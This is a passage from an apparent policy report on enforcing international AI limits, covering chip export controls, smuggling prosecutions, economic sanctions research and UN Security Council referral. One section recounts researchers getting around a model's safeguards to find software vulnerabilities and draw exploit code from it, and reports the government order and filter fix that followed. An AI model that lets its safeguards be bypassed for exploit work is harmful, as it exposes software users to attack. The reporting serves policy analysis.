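When the United States stopped the oil shipments, North Korea still had the fuel rods. Parties to an AI agreement could make a similar mistake. If a state has 1,600 hidden chips and another 100,000 under inspection, cutting off all its benefits at once gives it a reason to expel the inspectors monitoring the 100,000. The other parties could instead withdraw some benefits over the hidden chips and keep the rest conditional on continued inspections. Expulsion would also be less dangerous if the inspected chips needed licences to run, since they would stop working when the licences expired.

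### Violators with their own chips and models

Suspending a benefit hurts a violator only until it finds a replacement. Suppose two countries each get services worth 10 units a month from chips that other states license. If the licenses were suspended, a country with no chip industry might need 36 months to replace the chips, and would lose 360 units. A country whose own factories could cover 80% of its needs immediately, and the rest within a year, would lose 2 units a month for 12 months, or 24 units. If a violation were worth 40 units to each, the threat of suspension would deter only the country with no chip industry.

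Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging domestic supply chain for AI chips. Aarne and Petrie accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave a licensing system by producing unlicensed ones, although this would take time, giving others a chance to react. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers an agreement whose members cannot halt each other's AI development. Under such an agreement, he expects great powers to face only minor material pressure to comply, and thinks they would do so mainly to protect their reputations.

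According to Aarne and Petrie, no single state yet has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. They suggest that members of an agreement could spread production so that no state or bloc could make such chips alone. This would require the United States and China to give up the independence in chipmaking that both are spending heavily to achieve.

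## Denying chips and chipmaking equipment

No state can yet produce the most advanced AI chips alone, so other states can refuse to sell a violator what it cannot make itself. Export denial tries to remove the means to violate an agreement, whereas punishment only discourages violation. In the earlier deterrence example, an expected loss of 28 units would not deter a state that hoped to gain 40. If a chip shortage cut the state's chance of finishing the project to one in four, its expected gain would fall to 10, and the same threat would deter it.

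Suppliers can also refuse to sell before any violation has happened. They don't have to establish that a state broke the agreement or convince anyone that they would act later. But they lose sales every year, including sales to states that would have complied. An agreement that offers chips to attract members, as the MIRI draft does, can deny chips only to outsiders and to members caught violating it.

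### The firms and states that can refuse

Nvidia, in the United States, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. TSMC prints the circuits with lithography machines, which use light to draw patterns on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the most precise kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. ASML and Nikon, in Japan, sell an older kind that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Chip factories also need tools that deposit and etch thin layers, mostly from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. The fast memory in AI chips comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the online magazine Persuasion that this narrow supply chain would make a ban on superintelligence enforceable.

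A coalition has to block only one essential step in chipmaking, and the number of governments that must agree depends on the step. The Dutch government can block EUV machines alone. Blocking DUV machines takes the Netherlands and Japan, and blocking memory takes South Korea and the United States. If a step needs three governments and each independently has a 90% chance of refusing to sell, the chance that all three refuse is 73%. A single defector may be able to supply everything the buyer needs, in which case the other two have given up sales without stopping the buyer.

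The United States relies less on voluntary cooperation from other countries because of its Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the United States was able to stop TSMC from making chips for the Chinese company Huawei in 2020.

### American-led controls on China

The United States began restricting China's chip supply to slow China's military and AI industry. China had not broken any AI agreement, but the controls are still the closest thing to a test of whether denying chips can enforce limits on AI.

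In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful AI chips and of the tools for making advanced ones. Nvidia responded with slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and a year later Washington lowered the permitted performance. Washington updated the rules again in December 2024, but the Trump administration then went more than a year without another substantive update, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

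Allies followed more slowly, although the Dutch government, under American pressure, had already blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China in 2019. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands began requiring them for the more advanced DUV machines. Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 may now be running in Chinese factories, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Chinese engineers have used DUV machines to make Huawei's Ascend AI chips by exposing each silicon wafer several times, at higher cost and with more defects.

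ASML and Tokyo Electron may still repair such machines in China, although American toolmakers may not. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would close this gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban sales of advanced DUV machines to all of China, restrict five named Chinese chipmakers, and give allies 150 days to adopt matching rules before Washington applied its own rules to their companies. The Dutch government rejected the bill in November, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML earned nearly €11 billion in China in 2025, a third of its revenue, and its finance chief expects a full ban on servicing to cut revenue by 14 to 15%. Without maintenance, the Chinese factories' output would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months.

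### The change of policy on H200 chips

The Trump administration loosened the controls on chip exports to China. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has more memory. American officials hoped that selling an older chip would weaken China's drive to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The January 2026 rule capped exports to China at half the quantity that American customers bought, required testing in the United States and came with a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

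The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips. By May the United States had approved about ten Chinese buyers, but Nvidia had delivered no chips. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, Beijing wanted companies to use Chinese chips and reportedly feared that the H200s would carry hidden vulnerabilities because they had to pass through American territory.

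On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the American export control agency, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" (The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*). Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. At that price they would be worth about $18 billion, so either the count is too high or Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales. On 17 November Nvidia said that it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

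A day earlier, the United States had published a rule against renting chips abroad to Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre that gives a company based in China, or in one of about 20 other restricted countries, more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts serving such customers (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). A company just below the threshold could still reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days.

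Washington has also bargained with its export controls. In November 2025, as part of trade talks, it suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). By July 2026 it had not blacklisted a new company since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008 (S&P Global, 2026). A government that trades away its controls for tariff concessions would find it harder to convince a treaty violator that it will keep denying chips until the violation ends.

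### Smuggling and prosecutions

In five American cases, prosecutors describe routes to China through apparently legitimate companies and Southeast Asian transit points, with relabelled goods (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). In November 2025, prosecutors accused four people of exporting hundreds of Nvidia chips, including at least 50 H200s, through a front company with "Realtor" in its name (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, 2025). On the day Trump announced the H200 sales, the Justice Department revealed another network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s (The Wire China, *Chasing the Chip Smugglers*, 2026).

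The largest case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. Prosecutors say that a senior executive and two associates had a Southeast Asian company order $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least $510 million of which went to China. The group allegedly set up dummy equipment to fool auditors, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Federal authorities have also arrested the owner of a Californian company for allegedly smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China (Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*). Most of these claims remain unproven.

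The three largest cases total about $970 million, or roughly 24,000 chips if each costs $40,000 including its share of the server. That is probably a small part of all smuggled chips. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 alone, with a median estimate of 140,000. The true number is very uncertain, but even the low figure would fill six warehouses of 1,600 chips each.

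Suppliers do not always know where their products end up. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive did not recall how many chips the company had sold to Megaspeed or why it had stopped. The American government has reportedly considered blacklisting Megaspeed. The committee has not proved that the chips reached China.

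### Whether the controls slowed China

The first evidence that the controls hurt is China's limited chip output. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, each has roughly four-fifths of an H100's speed, so together they would equal about 480,000 H100s. Huawei got some of its supply by getting around the controls. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies, the silicon pieces inside finished chips, for companies that secretly passed them to Huawei.

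Chinese developers also keep seeking American chips. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said his problem was the chip ban, not money. Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The same article describes research that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. If so, the controls had serious gaps, but Chinese companies also thought the banned chips were worth the trouble of getting.

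The controls seem to have had only a modest effect on Chinese models. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. That gap does not measure the effect of the controls, because Chinese developers were already behind before the controls began in October 2022 and can catch up partly by learning from the outputs of American models.

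Critics say the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers they could not have won otherwise. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26% in 2021 to 7.6% in the first nine months of 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025). That drop exaggerates the shift because Nvidia's sales to China rose from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, while its sales elsewhere grew much faster. Stronger evidence for the critics' claim is Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200s that the United States offered. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

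The disagreement is about what China would have done if it could still buy freely. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the main controls, so it already wanted independence. But its large internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips until they feared losing access to them, and Huawei needed those companies as customers. Both sides can be right about different periods, if the controls leave China with less computing power in the first few years and a stronger rival industry later.

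The case for controlling equipment is stronger than the case for controlling chips. A smuggler can hide a server in a mislabelled crate, but a lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs its maker's engineers to install and maintain it. The machines are also much harder to copy than chips. A coalition could therefore refuse to sell the machines and still sell chips under inspection, which would give the buyer less reason to build its own chip industry.

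### The order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models. On 9 June the American company Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, was for selected partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff.

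Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says that weaker models, including some from competitors, could do the same. The company had an interest in saying so, but Lutnick's letter gave no reasons that outsiders could weigh against the company's account. Kessler later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and that there had been no interagency review, according to S&P Global.

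On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN), and access returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models.

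The legal basis is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software, without a transfer of technology or source code, was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the November rule on data centres departs from the same advice.

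The order denied access quickly. A government can take only hours to withdraw a model that runs on its own companies' servers, while a ban on servicing chip factories takes a year or more to have its effect. But the order also cut off American and allied users, and such an order does not stop a state from using a model it trained itself. Losing Fable 5 overnight gave allies a new reason to develop their own models.

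### How CoCom held together and why it ended

Western governments ran a similar system against the communist bloc for more than 40 years. CoCom, the group whose rules Toshiba Machine evaded, began work in Paris in 1950 and grew to 17 members, including Japan, Australia and most of NATO. Members kept common lists of forbidden goods, and each could veto another's request for an exception.

CoCom could not punish anyone, so the United States pressured countries and companies to comply. A 1951 law let it cut off aid to countries that sold banned goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents generally granted exemptions. The United States also required foreign companies to get its permission before reselling American goods. After the Toshiba and Kongsberg sales, Congress closed part of the American market to the companies involved. These threats mattered because CoCom's members depended on American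 aid, technology or customers, and because they shared a fear of the Soviet Union.

Members cooperated less where that fear was weaker. CoCom had stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union until 1957, when Britain announced it would stop applying the extra limits and most other members followed. In 1982 Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made with American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave up within months. The MATCH Act would also apply American law to allied companies, and the Dutch response suggests it could cause a similar dispute.

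CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and member states wanted to trade with Russia. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later, with Russia as a member. Its members agree on control lists by consensus, but each decides its own exports, which the others cannot veto. Since 2022 Russia has been able to obstruct additions to the lists, which is one reason why the United States, Japan and the Netherlands adopted their chip controls separately. An AI coalition that included China would have the same difficulty denying anything to China.

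### When the violator already owns chips

Refusing to sell chips does not affect those a violator already has. In July an American congressman asked Kessler why official guidance seemed to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips obtained through smuggling or loopholes. Kessler answered that companies without a licence should report themselves. Governments can order chips returned, but they are unlikely to recover them from a country that won't cooperate.

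Suppliers can still refuse repairs and software support. Nvidia says it provides neither for smuggled systems, but withholding them wears a cluster down slowly. If 9% of a violator's chips failed each year and it could replace none of them, about half would still be working after seven years.

Denial works better against dangerous projects that need more computing. The 1,600 chips in the warehouse could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week, so a later refusal to sell would not prevent that violation. The same chips would take about 20 years to complete a run a thousand times larger. Denial could therefore keep a small state with no chip factories from carrying out very large runs, if smugglers brought it only a few chips. Better algorithms would weaken that protection.

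Denial could at most limit the size of China's largest projects. The 1,600 chips would be about 0.3% of the Ascend chips that Huawei planned to make in 2026. Withdrawing maintenance from Chinese factories might reduce that output within 12 to 18 months, unless Chinese engineers learned to keep the machines running. If Huawei succeeded, it could also sell chips to other violators, so a coalition trying to deny chips to a third country would increasingly need China to refuse to sell to it as well.

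## Economic sanctions

Refusing to sell chips does little to a violator that already has enough of them. But other governments can still interfere with its exports, foreign borrowing and assets in foreign banks. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) defines economic sanctions as steps that one or more states take to limit their economic relations with another state in order to change its policies.

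### The choices

The mildest sanctions are travel bans and cuts in aid. Stronger ones include tariffs, bans on particular imports or exports, and asset freezes, which stop owners from using any property within the sanctioning state's reach. The strongest is a complete embargo.

Governments can aim economic sanctions at named people and companies, at a sector such as banking, or at a whole economy. On 16 November 2026 the European Union (EU) added 12 people and 101 organisations to its sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine (Council of the EU, *Ukraine*, 2026). The list includes nearly 50 Russian banks and financial institutions, the sole shareholder of Russia's largest online retailer, and companies that run oil refineries (Report, *EU Council imposes additional sanctions against 12 individuals, 101 entities*, 2026). The EU froze their assets and barred the 12 people from entering its territory.

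A sanctioned laboratory could move its work to a subsidiary that is not on the sanctions list. The US Treasury therefore extends its financial sanctions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Their stakes are added together, so holdings of 30% and 20% are enough. *BIS's 50% Rule*, in The National Law Review, explains this calculation for a similar rule on exports.

Primary sanctions bind the sanctioning state's own people and companies, while secondary sanctions threaten foreigners who keep trading with the target. Secondary sanctions work mainly because most international banks need access to US dollars. In December 2023, for example, Joe Biden authorised the Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry, and many banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began refusing or delaying Russian payments.

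Allies resent secondary sanctions, and Britain and the EU have passed "blocking statutes" that forbid their companies to obey some American sanctions. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) concluded that American attempts to coerce allies over Iran and Libya had never been effective, but that now looks too strong. When Donald Trump restored secondary sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU told its companies to ignore them, but the French oil company Total still gave up a large Iranian gas project because it could not risk losing American banks and investors.

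In an AI case, secondary sanctions could target a bank that handles payments for smuggled servers or a data centre abroad that rents chips to the violator. Sanctioning Chinese state banks would be much riskier, because China can retaliate.

### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, splitting some by target or goal to get 204 observations. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the scores. A product of 9 or more counted as a success. A case in which the state got everything it wanted but the sanctions played only a minor part scored 4 × 2 = 8, which counted as a failure. By this measure, 70 of the 204 observations (34%) were successes.

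Sanctions succeeded in 51% of cases with modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, but in only about 30% of cases where the goal was to weaken a state's military potential or force another major change. Making a government register a small cluster of chips would be a modest goal, and making it abandon a project it considers vital to its security would be a major one. Even the 30% overstates what sanctions achieve alone, because military or covert action accompanied seven of the nine successes against a state's military potential.

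Sanctions succeeded more often against friends (46%) than against antagonists (19%). On average, successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income and lasted 4.4 years, while failed ones cost 1.6% and lasted 8.4 years. The longer duration of failed sanctions does not prove that sanctions weaken over time, since a government that loses little by giving in will probably do so early. The typical sanctioning state or coalition had an economy about 105 times as large as the target's, so these averages are weak evidence about sanctions between the United States and China.

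Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of the same study had found among 115 cases. He concluded that force had settled 18 of them, 8 showed no evidence that the target had conceded, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

Pape asked whether sanctions work without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions contribute to a result. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of Hufbauer's co-authors, objected that Pape gave sanctions no credit when they worked alongside force. Her objection is fair for a government willing to use both, but Pape's figure is more relevant to a coalition that has ruled out force against a nuclear power. The later edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' study partly supports Pape, since seven of its nine successes against antagonists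 involved force or the threat of it.

Pape also separates sanctions from trade wars, which seek better terms of trade, and from economic warfare, which seeks to weaken an enemy's army rather than change its government's mind. Morgan and colleagues include trade disputes, which make up 48% of their 1,412 cases between 1945 and 2005. They count threats as well as sanctions that governments actually imposed. The results vary widely with the definition of success and the treatment of cases whose outcome is unknown:

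| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pape | 115 | Target concedes without force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412 | Target gives way at least partly | 27% |
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 | Goal at least partly met, with a real contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,024 with a known outcome | Target gives way at least partly | 37.5% |
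| Morgan and colleagues | 1,024 with a known outcome | Target gives way or negotiates a settlement | 56% |

The studies' findings on coalitions also differ. Morgan and colleagues found that sanctions succeeded 51% of the time when several states imposed them and 31% of the time when a single state did. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful and failed sanctions received the same amount of foreign cooperation on average, but that successful ones received more when the goal was major. Stopping an AI violation by a large state would be a major goal.

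### When the threat is enough

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that studies of imposed sanctions miss many successes, because a government that fears sanctions more than it values the disputed policy will usually give in when threatened. The governments that are sanctioned are mostly those that had already decided to endure the sanctions.

Suppose a coalition threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Thirty give in at once, and 14 of the other 70 give in after sanctions begin. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 20%, but threats and sanctions together succeed in 44% of cases. Neither figure includes governments that never broke the rules because they expected sanctions.

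Morgan and colleagues found some support for Drezner. If negotiated settlements count as successes, sanctions or threats succeeded in 576 cases. In 262 of these (45%), the target settled before any sanctions began. Threats might not work as well in an AI case, because governments may threaten mostly when they expect the target to give in, and many of these disputes were about ordinary trade.

Bapat and colleagues found that threats of sanctions were far more effective when the threatened costs were severe, according to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, an article on foreign aid and sanctions threats. An AI agreement would therefore benefit from naming its penalties in advance, while potential violators are still deciding whether to comply.

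### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, cut several large Russian banks off from the main international payment messaging system, and banned exports of chips and other technology to Russia. They later banned most seaborne imports of Russian oil and tried to cap the price that other buyers paid.

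The sanctions imposed on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022 did less damage than many economists expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5% that year, but by Russia's revised figures it shrank by less than 2%. It then grew by about 4% a year in 2023 and 2024 as the government spent heavily on the war. In December 2023 the US Treasury, which had an interest in showing results, estimated that the economy was more than 5% smaller than forecasters had expected before the invasion. That is more than the average loss in the successful sanctions cases that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, yet Russia kept fighting.

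Growth has since slowed. The economy shrank by 0.2% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, then grew by 1.3% in the second and 1% in the third, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Russian economy growth slows to 1 percent in third quarter* (2026). Vladimir Putin said on 1 December that growth over four years would exceed 11% and that unemployment was only 2.2%, according to Xinhua's *Russia's GDP grows 0.8 pct in first 9 months of 2026* (2026). Both figures make the economy look healthier than it is. Unemployment is low partly because the war has left civilian employers short of workers, and GDP includes the production of weapons that are soon destroyed.

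Sanctions explain only part of the slowdown in Russia's economy. Ukrainian attacks cut the output of Russian refineries by 18% in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg figures in Lebanon24's *الضربات الأوكرانية تضغط على الاقتصاد الروسي.. تراجع حاد في إنتاج النفط*. High inflation and weak private investment have also held the economy back, and sanctions are only one cause of the weak investment.

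Whether sanctions on Russia have failed depends on their purpose. The EU says it wants to weaken Russia's ability to wage war (European External Action Service, *What are EU sanctions against Russia?*). Pape would call that economic warfare, and it may have partly worked, although nobody can observe the army Russia would have built without sanctions. If the purpose was to make Russia end the war, sanctions had not worked by November 2026, nearly five years after the invasion.

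Third countries have helped Russia adapt to sanctions. The EU's November list includes companies in China, the United Arab Emirates, Oman and the Seychelles that buy Russian oil products. In the study by Hufbauer and colleagues, sanctions episodes in which another major power helped the target lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with fewer than six for the rest.

The sanctioning states have also disagreed. The United States suggested that the EU resume buying Russian gas as part of a possible ceasefire, but the European Commission refused and said it would keep the sanctions until the war was completely over (UA.News' *The EU has approved a new package of sanctions against Russia*). On 23 November the EU moved against more banks, along with soldiers and athletes (Euronews' *EU goes after Russia's banks, soldiers and athletes in new sanctions package* (2026)). Hufbauer and colleagues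 advise against adding sanctions gradually like this because it gives the target time to find new suppliers and rally its people.

### The rare-earth dispute between the United States and China

Rare earths are 17 metals used in products such as electric motors, missiles and electronics. China refines most of the world's supply, with estimates ranging from about 70%, in Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026), to more than 90%, in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

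In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms companies need. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that most observers saw this as retaliation for new American chip controls. In April 2025 Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, eventually to 145%. China answered with tariffs of 125% and began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks a shortage of rare-earth magnets forced Ford to close a car factory in Chicago for a week. The two governments cut their tariffs in May.

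The dispute escalated again that autumn. In September the United States adopted its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms. In October China added five more rare earths to its controls and claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese material, much as the United States does for chips. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea three weeks later, the United States suspended its ownership rule in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth restrictions (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026)). Trump also shelved the 100% tariff, and China suspended its ban on the other minerals.

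Both sides kept the ability to hurt each other. China still requires licences for the seven rare earths it restricted in April 2025, and the United States still bans sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. In November 2026 the two governments extended most of the suspensions to 10 January 2027, and China extended the one on gallium and related minerals to 27 January. But the United States announced plans that month for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond.

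Much of this was a trade war in Pape's sense, so it does not prove that the United States would back down over a dangerous AI project. A president might accept closed car factories to stop one. But each government now knows roughly how much harm the other can do and how quickly.

### Sanctions against an AI violation

Sanctions are usually too slow to stop a training run. Successful sanctions episodes last 4.4 years on average, long enough for a warehouse of 1,600 chips to complete more than 200 banned runs.

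Financial measures against a private laboratory can work quickly. A government can freeze a company's accounts within hours, and a company that rents foreign chips or depends on foreign investors may soon be unable to pay its bills. These measures would have little effect on a laboratory that its own government funds at home.

Most sanctions would have to work as a deterrent, by making a violator's expected loss larger than its gain. Take a small state with an economy of $100 billion that hopes to earn $5 billion from a forbidden model. If sanctions cost it 3.3% of its income each year for 4.4 years, the average for successful cases, it would lose about $14.5 billion. If the chance of detection is 0.7 and the chance that detection leads to sanctions is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.6 × $14.5 billion = $6.1 billion, which is enough to deter it.

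But if the state's leaders give each year's losses only 80% of the weight of the previous year's, the total falls to about $10.3 billion and the expected loss to $4.3 billion, so they would go ahead. Sanctions twice as severe for half as long would raise the expected loss to about $5.3 billion and deter them again. This is another reason to impose strong sanctions immediately.

Sanctions that cost a $20 trillion economy 2% of its income for a year would do $400 billion of damage. With the same chances of detection and response, the expected loss would be $168 billion, enough to deter a violator that expects to gain $100 billion. But if the violator could do $300 billion of damage to the coalition in return, and this cut the chance of a response to 0.1, the expected loss would be only $28 billion. It would also be $28 billion if the coalition were as likely to respond as before but agreed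 to a truce after two months. A major power could therefore escape most of the penalty by threatening retaliation that discourages sanctions, or by retaliating until the coalition agrees to a truce.

Sanctions suit ongoing violations that the violator can still reverse, such as refusing to admit inspectors or keeping unregistered chips. They are most promising against a small state that trades heavily with the coalition and wants good relations with it, especially if its motive is commercial. Sanctions imposed after a forbidden training run has finished might still deter the violator and similar countries from further runs, though nobody has evidence for this. Hufbauer and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that sanctions in military conflicts modestly deterred both the target and similar countries from starting other conflicts over the next five years.

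A coalition could tell that sanctions were failing without waiting years. One sign would be new trade routes. If the coalition's exports of servers to the violator fell by $1 billion while a neighbouring country's rose by $900 million, the sanctions would mostly be raising the price the violator paid. Other signs would be steady electricity use at the suspected site and coalition governments exempting their own companies before the violator had conceded anything.

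Economic damage alone is a poor measure of whether sanctions have succeeded, as Russia's case shows. The coalition should instead set a date by which inspectors must be inside the building. If they are not inside by then, the coalition will have to choose a stronger response or accept the violation, because waiting longer would give the violator more time to use its chips.

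## Referral to the UN Security Council

If the deadline for admitting inspectors passes and the building is still closed, the coalition can refer the case to the UN Security Council. No other body can order every UN member to impose sanctions, or authorise force against a state that has attacked nobody. Five of the Council's 15 members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) are permanent and hold vetoes. The UN General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms.

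### What the Council can order

Under Article 35 of the UN Charter, any member state can bring a dispute to the Council. Article 99 lets the Secretary-General raise a threat to peace, and some treaty bodies, such as the IAEA, can report a violator directly. An AI agreement would therefore not need its own referral clause, although a finding by its inspectors would strengthen the case. The Council does not have to act on a referral. When the IAEA's Board reported Syria over its destroyed reactor in 2011, Russia and China opposed action and the Council took none.

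Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Council its powers of compulsion. Under Article 39, the Council first decides whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Article 41 then allows measures without armed force, such as cutting trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations. If the Council considers those measures inadequate, Article 42 allows military action, even if the Council has not tried sanctions first. The Council has no army, so it authorises willing states to act, as it did in November 1990 against Iraq's occupation of Kuwait.

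All UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 of the UN Charter that duty overrides their obligations under other treaties. A government can therefore stop selling servers on the Council's orders without worrying about breaking a trade agreement. A coalition acting without a Council decision would have to justify the same step as a countermeasure or find an exception in the trade agreement.

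The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace." The Council has applied the phrase to terrorism, the spread of nuclear weapons and, in 2014, the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could apply the phrase to a forbidden AI training run if enough members agreed. The Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023 and has returned to the subject several times, most recently in September 2026, when the American and Chinese delegates disagreed about regulation. None of these meetings produced a binding limit on AI development.

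### How the veto works

Article 27 of the UN Charter requires nine votes for any Security Council decision. A permanent member can veto a substantive proposal by voting against it, but it cannot veto a procedural one, and an abstention does not count as a veto. On 12 March 2026, 11 members approved the agenda for a meeting about sanctions on Iran, with China and Russia against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, according to *Iran* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council. The vote was procedural, so the meeting went ahead. On 17 September the members split the same way over monitoring those sanctions, but this proposal was substantive, so the Chinese and Russian votes defeated it.

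Article 27 also says a party to a dispute must abstain from voting, but only on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement. Under that chapter, the Council can recommend steps, such as admitting inspectors, but cannot impose sanctions. Members have rarely observed the rule. Argentina's abstention in 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires, is usually cited as the last clear example. Governments avoid the duty by describing a dispute as a "situation" or by not naming the Charter chapter.

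If inspectors suspected a hidden cluster in China or the United States, then under a strict reading of the UN Charter, that country could not veto a Security Council request to open the site. Another permanent member still could, and the accused country could lawfully ignore the request if it passed. The accused country could also veto sanctions under Chapter VII.

### Iran, from the finding to the deal

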